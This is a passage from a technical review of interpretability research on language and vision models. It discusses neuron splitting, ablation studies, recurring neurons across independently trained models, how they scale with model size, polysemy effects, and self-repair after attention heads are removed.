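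This seems to conflict with the dead neurons in OPT's early layers, because features do not need to share neurons if most of a layer is idle. There may be no contradiction, though, since the two model families use different activation functions, and the largest numbers of dead neurons occur in OPT models much bigger than any of these Pythia models. Dead neurons and shared neurons could also occur in the same layer if training fails to use the spare neurons.

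### One coarse neuron becomes several finer ones

A larger model may also divide one broad feature among several neurons, which researchers call neuron splitting. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a small model might have a single neuron that responds to all tokens in capitals, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and people shouting online.

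A probe for all-caps tokens would then give a misleading result. Suppose half of these tokens are abbreviations, 30% are constants and 20% are shouting, and the larger model has a perfect neuron for each use.

| Neurons in the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: the all-capitals neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large model: abbreviations only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Large model: abbreviations and constants | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
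| Large model: all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting makes the feature look less concentrated in the large model, even though every neuron has become more specialized. Superposition would produce a similar drop in the single-neuron score. Checking which neurons activate together can distinguish the two. With splitting, an abbreviation activates only its own neuron, while in superposition it activates several shared neurons at once.

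The all-capitals case is a proposed explanation for the probe scores. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace one neuron splitting across model sizes, but they found finer-grained neurons of this kind within a single model. Different neurons responded to athletes in different sports, though most turned out to respond to anything connected with their sport. The apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

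### Removing one French neuron

Features of a whole passage, such as its language, often had a neuron that seemed dedicated to them, mostly in the middle layers. To test whether the models used these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and measured the change in loss. Removing a French neuron clearly raised the loss on French text and had almost no effect on other text, but the increase on French text depended heavily on the size of the model.

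| Model | Neurons | Rise in loss on French text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12,288 | 8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 524,288 | 0.2% |

The effect fell about 40-fold while the number of neurons rose about 43-fold, from 12,288 to 524,288. If a neuron's effect is inversely proportional to the total number of neurons, the 8% effect in the smaller model should fall to 0.19% in the larger one. The match is close, but it rests on one neuron in each of two models, and rounding alone means the true fall could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 55-fold.

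Even an exact match would not rule out redundancy. Suppose that 43 neurons in the large model together do what one neuron does in the small model. There are at least three ways they could be arranged, shown here in idealized form:

| Arrangement | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing all 43 | Text that suffers when one is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each covers a different part of French | 0.2% | 8% | one kind of French text |
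| All are copies, and their outputs add up | 0.2% | 8% | all French text, slightly |
| Any one can be lost because others make up for it | almost none | 8% | almost none |

Removing neurons in groups would identify the last arrangement, but it would not distinguish specialized neurons from copies, since removing one of 43 copies also removes one forty-third of the signal. To tell them apart, researchers would need to check whether the neurons activate on the same tokens, or whether the remaining neurons could reproduce the missing one's activity after a change of weights.

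The French experiment did not include these tests, so the small effect in the larger model does not show that its French neuron is redundant. Either neuron splitting or a larger number of French-detecting neurons in different layers would be enough to explain the effect, as the larger model has 32 layers and the smaller one has six. A sparse probe is also poorly suited to finding copies, because once it includes one, the others add no information.

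Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that removing individual neurons that detected a person's gender or occupation barely affected the model's answers about those facts. They suggest that earlier layers may already have computed the fact, or that other neurons may also encode it.

Language-specific neurons can matter as a group in larger models. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that Tang and colleagues (2024) identified sets of neurons that respond mainly to one language and found that switching off a set made the model worse at that language. A neuron can therefore have a tiny effect on its own even if its group has a large effect.

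### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, posted in August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for such groups in much larger models. They used 46 tasks in four domains: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine in reasoning about the physical world and nine in social reasoning. They took the domains from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a different network in the human brain, although many of the tasks have not been tested in brain scanners.

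Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". For every feed-forward neuron, Han and colleagues calculated

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model's preference towards the original answer. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.1, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and also influences the answer. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of swapping each neuron's activation without a separate experiment for each one.

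For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, two tasks therefore shared about 23% of their neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains.

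Even a 6% overlap is far more than chance, since two random selections of 0.1% of a model's neurons would share only 0.1% of their members. The chosen neurons cluster in the middle and later layers, which somewhat raises the overlap expected by chance, but some neurons still seem useful in several domains. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks.

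To test the neurons' effects, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model did another. When both tasks were in the same domain, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when the domains differed. The selectivity varied a great deal between domains:

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
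|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The large result for formal reasoning is less surprising because several of its tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three. However, grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts recovered the four domains much less accurately than grouping them by their neurons, so shared wording is not the whole explanation.

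These falls reflect more than the loss of the neurons, because Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues proposed, this is a dose of −1 instead of 0. Setting the neurons in one 32B model to zero reduced the average fall within the domain from 19.6 to 8.5 points for language and from 32.9 to 6.2 points for formal reasoning. The effects remained selective, but the model could do most of the tasks without these neurons.

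The division is also clear only among the most influential neurons. At the strictest threshold, the top 0.05%, the overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them. At 5%, it was only 1.4 times as large, and disrupting neurons from one domain lowered the 32B model's performance in the others by about 17 points. A small core of each set is specialized, and many less influential neurons contribute to several domains.

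### Whether size made a difference

All six models had the same general pattern, with no steady trend from the smallest to the largest:

| Model | Feed-forward neurons per layer | Layers | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Fall within domains | Fall between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 32,768 | 40 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 23.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 64 | 12.4% | 2.6% | 24.0 points | 2.1 points |
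| OLMo 2 32B | 27,648 | 64 | 13.9% | 2.3% | 26.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28,672 | 80 | 11.7% | 3.3% | 18.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29,568 | 80 | 14.2% | 3.5% | 25.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Mistral Large 123B | 28,672 | 88 | 12.5% | 2.9% | 23.1 points | 2.7 points |

Comparisons within a family don't show a consistent trend with size either. From the smaller model to the larger, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between domains falls from 4.8 to 4.1 for the two Qwen models and rises from 3.5 to 4.3 for the two Mistral models.

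The table is also a poor test of width. The number of parameters varies fivefold, but the number of feed-forward neurons per layer hardly changes. The largest model has fewer neurons per layer than the smallest, and less than twice as many in total. The models differ much more in depth and residual stream size, and they also differ in training data.

Han and colleagues also ran the procedure on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. On the language tasks, it got both versions of a prompt right 77% of the time. On the other domains, it did so only 3% to 9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, mostly because it chose the same answer for both versions. The overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

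This is a useful control for the method, because if the prompts or the scoring procedure automatically produced four separate groups, the groups should have appeared in GPT-2 small too. It also suggests that some specialization for language doesn't require billions of parameters.

The comparison with GPT-2 small can't show that size causes the separation between kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 small is much smaller than the other models, but it is also older, trained on different text and not trained to follow instructions. Most importantly, it can't do the reasoning tasks, so it may have no reasoning neurons. A small model that could do them might have the same organization as the larger models. The measurement is also coarse at this size. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37, and two tasks that share a single neuron have an overlap of 1.4%.

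A better test of size would compare models from one family, trained on the same text, using only tasks that every size can do. The Pythia models come closer to this. Dravid and colleagues found that as Pythia models grow, the neurons that recur across independently trained models shift towards specialized text such as code and mathematics.

### Specialization without separate groups

Neurons can specialize without forming a distinct group. *Distributed Specialization*, a study of GPT-2 and Pythia models, removed neurons from the last feed-forward layer and measured the effect on predictions of rare and common tokens. Rare tokens depended on an additional set of highly influential neurons, which emerged gradually during training. But when the experimenters grouped the layer's neurons by activity, these specialists were spread across the groups about as widely as randomly chosen neurons.

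This is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, who compared the neurons that different tasks use but didn't test whether those neurons cluster by activity. Rare tokens also occur in all kinds of text, so there is less reason to expect their neurons to work as a single group.

Separate computations can also share the same neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separate sets of directions in a layer's activity, where each direction can involve many neurons. In language models, they could disrupt the directions for grammar and for meaning separately, even though the two sets involved overlapping neurons. This overlap can make a network look less specialized than it is, and comparing model sizes by individual neurons alone could miss changes in how computations are separated within the same neurons.

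## Neurons that recur across independently trained models

Probes and token-detector counts find only the kinds of neuron that researchers decide to look for. Another method is to look for neurons that behave the same way in separately trained models. The models start from different random weights, so a neuron that appears in both probably reflects a pattern in the data rather than an accident of one training run. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta Neurons, and in June 2026 they reported how the number of them changes with model size.

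### Matching neurons between two models

They ran the same inputs through two models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart, a rule known as mutual nearest neighbours. Suppose that models A and B have two neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
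| A2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A1 and B1 match because 0.8 is the highest value in both its row and its column. A2 is also most similar to B1, but B1 is more similar to A1, so A2 has no match despite its fairly high correlation of 0.6. The rule has no minimum correlation, so a match could be weak.

Two language models often split the same text into different tokens. One might split "redundancy" after "red" and the other after "redund". Dravid and colleagues kept only the token boundaries that both models share and averaged each neuron's activations between consecutive shared boundaries. In this example, each neuron gets one value for the whole word. For images, they resampled the activation maps to a common grid.

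| | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Families | Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5 | OpenCLIP, DINOv2, Pixio, several diffusion models |
| Parameters | about 100 million to 30 billion | about 80 million to 5 billion |
| Feed-forward neurons | about 40,000 to 2 million | about 40,000 to 600,000 |
| Inputs for matching | about 10 million tokens | 50,000 generated images |

Each vision comparison paired a diffusion model, which generates images, with a model that analyses them. The inputs had to be generated images because a diffusion model's activations exist only while it is generating. Using generated images could have distorted the matches, but in a check with two of the analysing models, they gave about 93% as many matches as real photographs, and most of the matches were the same.

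Larger models have more neurons to compare, so the number of matches might rise with size even if the matches were coincidental. One baseline tested this with untrained networks, which had few matches and no consistent trend with size. The other used two trained models but shuffled the inputs to one of them, so that the correlations compared responses to unrelated pieces of text or image. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each neuron activates but destroys any real correspondence. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no consistent trend. With the inputs aligned, even the pair of Pythia 160M and the smallest GPT-2 had 2,672 matches.

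### A growing number and a shrinking share

In both language and vision models, the number of recurring neurons grew as the total number of neurons to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7, so their share of all neurons fell as models grew. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons as another has about ten times as many recurring ones, and their share is about a fifth of the smaller model's. That fraction would be 14% at an exponent of 0.5 and 31% at 0.7.

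These exponents are relative to the number of neurons, which grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The language models span a 50-fold range in neurons but a 300-fold range in parameters, so an exponent of 0.6 in neurons corresponds to about 0.4 in parameters. Larger models in these families are also deeper, so the exponents describe the effect of scale, not width alone.

The fitted curves account for about 99% of the variation, but each covers only three to six model sizes, and four of the ten cover just three. Three points often lie close to some power law. A safer conclusion is that the number of recurring neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons. This held for every pair of families in the main analysis, when a neuron had to recur in three families at once, and under a looser rule that matched two neurons if each was among the other's several closest counterparts.

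Larger models may also differ from smaller ones in how much text they trained on. To rule this out, Dravid and colleagues matched pairs of Pythia models that had the same size and training text but different random seeds. After about 300 billion tokens, the counts were:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Recurring neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
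| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here is 0.68 and had barely changed since about 50 billion tokens. After 2 billion tokens, the exponent was 1.11, and the two 410M models shared 9,770 neurons, nearly twice the final number. One possible reason is that all the models first learn the same simple features, such as common words, and later reuse many of those neurons in ways that differ between runs.

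Some of the decline in share may come from dead or duplicate neurons rather than from changes in how clean the neurons are. A dead neuron can't correlate with anything, and Voita and colleagues found more dead neurons in larger OPT models, which would lower the share of matches in comparisons that include OPT. Duplicates could also lower the share, because if one model has three copies of a neuron and the other has one, only one of the three can match. Neither seems likely to explain the whole trend, because the exponents were similar in comparisons without OPT and barely changed under the looser matching rule, which lets some duplicates match.

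The trend does not hold for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, which showed no steady growth in recurring neurons as it got larger. Its training adds a constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their earlier values. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among the neurons.

### A budget for clean neurons

To explain why the share shrinks, they propose a model in which features compete for a limited amount of clean representation. It has four assumptions:

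1. The importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to 1/r^β, where β is greater than 1. If β is 2, the second feature is a quarter as important as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as important.
2. Each feature has an isolation score s. In the neuron that represents it best, s is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three-quarters of the neuron's variance.
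3. The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance times log(1 + s). The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy reading of the feature, which leaves a fraction 1/(1 + s) of the feature's variance uncertain. A score of 1 halves the uncertainty, but halving it again takes a score of 3, and the next halving takes a score of 7.
4. The scores add up to at most κN, where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. This follows from a limit on the average variance per neuron.

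At the best allocation, a little more isolation must bring the same benefit for every feature that has any. The benefit of a small increase in s is importance/(1 + s), so 1 + s has to be proportional to importance. If r₀ is the rank at which the score reaches zero, then

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and s = 0 for the rest.

Adding up the scores gives a total of roughly r₀^β/(β − 1). This has to equal the budget κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β).

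The last step connects isolation to matching. If the best neurons for a feature in two models both have score s, and whatever else they respond to is unrelated, their correlation is s/(1 + s). That is 0.75 for a score of 3 but only 0.33 for a score of 0.5. A feature should therefore produce a match if its score is above some threshold τ. The lowest-ranked feature that passes is at rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), which is a fixed fraction of r₀. It follows that

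number of recurring neurons ∝ N^(1/β).

Since β is greater than 1, the exponent is less than 1. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β from 2 down to about 1.4.

Here are the scores for β = 2, κ = 1 and a threshold of 3:

| Feature's rank | Score with 10,000 neurons | Score with 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| 75 | 0.8 | 177 |
| 200 | 0 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

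The smaller network has about 50 features above the threshold and the larger one about 500, so a hundredfold increase in neurons gives a tenfold increase in recurring ones. Features that were already isolated also become much cleaner. The average score of recurring neurons grows as N^(1 − 1/β), again tenfold here. Isolation per remaining neuron falls tenfold, because the number of these neurons grows a hundredfold while their total isolation grows only tenfold. Dravid and colleagues call this separation into a cleaner group and a mixed background the Neuron Polarization Effect.

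The derivation depends on some strong assumptions. One is that features outnumber neurons at every size, which is disputed in research on superposition in large models. The derivation also leaves β free, so it explains why the exponent is below 1 but doesn't predict its value.

A less obvious problem is that the example lets a feature gain isolation without limit. The top-ranked feature takes at least half of the budget, which, taken literally, means that a single neuron carries at least half of the layer's variance. The capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues doesn't allow this, and in it the number of features with their own dimension grows in proportion to width. The shrinking share therefore depends on assuming that making a clean neuron even cleaner is always worthwhile.

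In simulations, the matching procedure recovered exponents within about 0.05 of 1/β. But Dravid and colleagues built the predicted scores into the artificial neurons, so the simulations test only the matching step and can't show that trained networks divide up their neurons this way.

### Whether the recurring neurons become cleaner

The prediction about polarization is easier to test than the budget itself, but testing it requires a measure of how clean a neuron is. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared the direction that each neuron adds to the residual stream with the output direction of every token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is zero for a bell curve and high if a few values are far from the rest. A neuron that strongly affects the scores of "Monday", "Tuesday" and a few similar tokens would have high excess kurtosis.

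In Pythia, the average selectivity of recurring neurons' effects on the output rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. The measure covers only a neuron's effect on the output, so a neuron could promote a handful of tokens and still respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

For vision models, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was given the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active. It classified a neuron as monosemantic if one visual feature explained all 20 images. The test used five sets of 100 recurring neurons and five sets of 100 others at each model size. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the share of neurons classified as monosemantic rose with size among recurring neurons and fell among the others.

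These ratings are informative but far from perfect. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 used a neuron's top 20 images to try to identify five other activating images in a set of ten. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of neurons rated monosemantic also fell as the number of images GPT-5.4 was given rose from 2 to 50, as expected if extra images reveal features that the first few missed. But the gap between recurring and other neurons, which matters more for the comparison, stayed about the same.

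A third measure, which works for both kinds of model, is the excess kurtosis of a neuron's input before the activation function. It is high when a neuron usually responds weakly but occasionally responds strongly. In Pythia and OpenCLIP, it also rose with model size for recurring neurons, while it stayed flat or fell slightly for the other neurons.

### What they respond to

If larger models isolate features further down the ranking, more of their recurring neurons should respond to specialized material. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each recurring neuron in Pythia and recorded the type of document each passage came from. They scored each document type by dividing its share of these passages by its share of the text. Code makes up 12% of the tokens, so it would score 2 if 24% of the top passages were code.

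As the models grew, code and mathematics became increasingly over-represented among the recurring neurons, while ordinary prose and conversation declined. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so this was not because the larger ones had seen more code. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift. Random samples of other neurons sometimes favoured one category, but this did not change consistently with model size.

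One neuron in the middle of Pythia 6.9B shows how specific a recurring neuron can be. The experimenters chose it because the passages of ordinary training text that activated it most were JavaScript code. They used it to search a separate collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the top ones until their total length matched that of all the JavaScript in the collection.

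The table compares this with other ways of choosing the same amount of code. The last column gives the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on new JavaScript after further training on the selected functions. Its perplexity before this training was 6.73.

| Method of selection | F1 score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-recurring "JavaScript" neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
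| Recurring JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The non-recurring neuron came from the same layer, and its top passages had also looked like JavaScript. On the new collection it responded to web programming more broadly, including a great deal of PHP, so the top passages had again given too narrow a picture. Asking Pythia 6.9B directly to name each function's language also scored 0.98, but this took about twice as long because it used the whole model.

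The comparison uses one neuron of each kind, and the recurring one was the strongest JavaScript candidate among the matches. It therefore shows how selective a recurring neuron can be, but the average recurring neuron may be much less selective.

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether a model depends on its recurring neurons. In Pythia 160M, they set the activations of 2,672 recurring neurons to zero, about 7% of the model's 36,864 neurons. Perplexity on the validation text rose sharply, and far more than when they zeroed 2,672 other neurons from the same layers, averaged over five random selections. This fits the idea that recurring neurons represent the most important features. But they tested only one small model, so the result can't show whether recurring neurons matter more or less as models grow. Setting the activations to zero instead of their average values may also have exaggerated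 the damage.

### Studies that found no gain with size

Other researchers have measured the interpretability of neurons without first selecting those that recur, and their results are less encouraging. Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants to predict which images would excite a unit, and found that units in larger models were no easier to interpret. Units in two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder to interpret than those in GoogLeNet. Pre-training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no real difference either.

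The experiment sampled about 85 units from each model, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between the averages of two models. It could easily have missed a change in a small group, because a group that makes up 5% of units would contribute only about four to each sample.

A 2024 follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the human participants with software that judges how similar images look. The software's scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's, close to the highest possible given the noise in the human data. This made it feasible to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Model averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, and GoogLeNet again had the highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower averages, with a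 correlation of about −0.5. Accuracy is only a rough proxy for model size, since it also depends on training methods and data.

The most interpretable units scored about the same in nearly all models, and most of the difference between models came from the least interpretable ones. Some models had two distinct clusters of units, one easy to interpret and one with scores only slightly better than chance. Relatively wide layers tended to score higher than narrow ones, which suggests that width helps, but layer width often varies with depth, which also affected the scores.

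The software's average score for a ResNet-50 rose to about 0.93 after the first pass over the training data, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes appear early and that more complex ones later replace them. The early peak in recurring neurons in Pythia may have a similar cause, since simple features would be both easy to interpret and common to different training runs.

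In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to automate the whole process for language models. They gave it passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked for a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so an explanation with no predictive value scores about zero.

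Most explanations of neurons scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply as the explained model grew. OpenAI suggests that larger models may do worse because their later layers are harder to explain.

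A neuron that responds to a single feature could still score low if GPT-4 failed to recognize the feature or couldn't describe it briefly, so a low score doesn't always mean that a neuron is polysemantic. If neurons in larger models respond to more specialized or abstract features, scores could fall even as the neurons become more selective.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain, by repeatedly explaining a direction and adjusting it to fit the explanation better. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found in one layer scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the neurons. Some gap was inevitable because the search was designed to raise the score, but one this large suggests that the layer represents many describable features that no single neuron isolates.

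### How the average can fall while some neurons improve

These results don't necessarily conflict with a growing group of clean neurons. Suppose that the recurring share falls from 17% to 5%, roughly as it did between Pythia 14M and 410M. The percentages of clean neurons in this table are made up for illustration:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Total neurons | 3,072 | 98,304 |
| Recurring share | 17% | 5% |
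| Clean neurons among the recurring | 60% | 80% |
| Clean neurons among the rest | 20% | 15% |
| Clean neurons overall | 27% | 18% |
| Number of clean neurons | about 820 | about 18,000 |

The overall percentage of clean neurons falls by a third, even though recurring neurons are cleaner in the large model and it has 22 times as many clean neurons in total. The overall percentage would still have fallen, to 23%, if the percentage among non-recurring neurons had stayed at 20%. A random sample of neurons would therefore suggest that scale makes models harder to read, while a search for the best neurons would suggest the opposite.

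The effect is hard to avoid at the measured exponents. With an exponent of 0.6 and 50 times as many neurons, the recurring share falls to about a fifth of its earlier value. The gap between recurring neurons and the rest would have to grow almost fivefold to contribute as much to the average as before. If the gap is measured in percentage points and already exceeds about 21 in the smaller model, it can't grow that much, because it would have to pass 100.

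The allocation model predicts a total isolation of κN, so the average per neuron is κ at every size, and scale only changes how unevenly it is distributed among neurons. This would explain the lack of a trend in the human experiment. A background that becomes more mixed would also fit the 2024 finding that the worst units account for most of the difference between models.

The match is only partial. In the 2024 study, the best units didn't improve from one model to another, though they already scored about 0.95 and had little room to improve. The vision studies also differ, because Dravid and colleagues examined feed-forward neurons in transformers, whereas most units in the human experiment were channels in convolutional networks. A stronger test would give people the same image task with recurring and non-recurring neurons from one family of models at several sizes.

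### A cleaner group or a stricter selection

Matching neurons across models by correlation favours clean neurons, which should correlate more strongly with their counterparts, so it is unsurprising that recurring neurons are more selective than the rest at any given model size. The rise in their selectivity with model size is more interesting, but the matching could also explain part of it.

Recurring neurons can appear more selective in larger models just because they make up a smaller share of all neurons. If selectivity followed the same exponential distribution in every model, with an average of 1, and matching picked only the most selective neurons, the top 16.8% (the recurring share in Pythia 14M) would average 2.8 and the top 5.3% (the share in Pythia 410M) would average 3.9. The recurring group would appear 40% more selective even though the distribution was the same. Real matching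 doesn't select strictly by selectivity, but any procedure that favours selective neurons and keeps a smaller share of neurons in larger models will tend to have the same effect.

The unmatched neurons provide a partial check. In this example, their average would rise from 0.64 to 0.84 because the larger model leaves more fairly selective neurons unmatched. But in the vision models, the share of unmatched neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic fell. Stricter selection can't easily explain that drop, so the vision results are better evidence for real polarization. The language-model results are less decisive because the average for the unmatched neurons stayed near zero. Comparing a fixed share at every size, such as the most selective 5% of all neurons, would help distinguish real polarization from stricter selection.

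A neuron can lack a match without being mixed. The other model may have split its feature among several neurons, or may not have learned it. Matching individual neurons also doesn't show whether models share features as directions across many neurons.

What counts as one feature is also partly a matter of judgement. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" but polysemantic if each species is a separate feature. They therefore treat their measures as evidence about trends between groups of neurons, and leave open how many neurons are truly monosemantic.

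### When one word has two meanings

A further problem in language models is that a neuron may respond to a word regardless of its meaning. A neuron that detects the word "bank" would be active in sentences about loans and about rivers, so it could be mistaken for one that mixes two unrelated features. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this affects the evidence for superposition.

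They used 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and compared feed-forward activations at the target word in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (loans) twice | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "lender" and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a word used in two senses, such as "bank", activated more of the same neurons than two words with the same meaning, such as "bank" and "lender". This suggests that shared neurons do not mostly reflect shared meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

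To put the effect on a common scale, Ait Hou and Hwa divided the difference in overlap between those two conditions by the difference between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. A positive ratio means that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. The ratio was 0.45 for LLaMA-2-70B. It generally fell with depth, for example from 0.74 in the first layer of GPT-2 to 0.29 in the last, as expected if later layers determine which meaning applies.

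Among neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word. That figure comes from a dataset built from words with several meanings, so it greatly overstates the effect on ordinary text. Correcting for neurons that detect word forms removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in a middle layer of GPT-2, and from 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative lower bound, because the correction considered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. They accept that genuine superposition also exists.

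The error might also grow with size in some layers. In the first layer of Pythia, the ratio was 0.84 at 1 billion parameters and 0.91 at both 6.9 and 12 billion. The token vectors that enter the network had similar values, so the rise may have little to do with the neurons. But comparing early layers could make larger models look more polysemantic than they are.

The measures that Dravid and colleagues used for language models don't count overlaps between meanings, so this problem affects them less directly. It matters more for interpreting what recurring neurons detect. A neuron that detects the word "bank" in every context should be easy to match across models, because the word is common in English training data. It could also rate as highly selective if it affects the scores of only a few tokens. Some of the clean, recurring neurons may therefore be word detectors, which are easy to label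 but reveal little about how a model represents meaning.

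## Removing retrieval heads from small and large Pythia models

In November 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether larger models cope better with losing units by ablating attention heads in six Pythia models of different sizes, comparing the models at similar amounts of damage. The three smallest models made up for all of the loss, and the two largest for about a third of it. To measure this, they had to separate the damage itself from self-repair, which researchers had known about since 2022.

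### How researchers discovered self-repair

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while tracing the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Three heads, the name movers, attend to the indirect object, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Removing all three together lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Among the eight strongest backup heads, only four had behaved much like name movers before the removal. Two had attended equally to both names, and two had copied "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, because it makes backup heads useful to a network.

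In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters could partly compensate for a disrupted layer even though it had been trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

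Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from whole layers to single heads and from special prompts to ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has restored 0.3, which is self-repair. They found it in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters, mostly in later layers. It was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes restoring more than the removal had taken away. They did not compare models at equal damage, so they left open whether self-repair weakens with size.

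Some of the repair came from rescaling rather than from spare units. A model rescales its final vector to a standard size before scoring the possible next tokens. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If the vector becomes 2% shorter, for example, a lead of 10 logits grows by about 0.2. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

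To explain the remaining repair, they tentatively suggest that several heads can do the same job and that the first to do it also signals that it is done. If that head is removed, no signal is sent and a later head does the job. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads did start copying names when given the input that normally goes to the name movers. But some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

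### Heads that copy and heads that suppress

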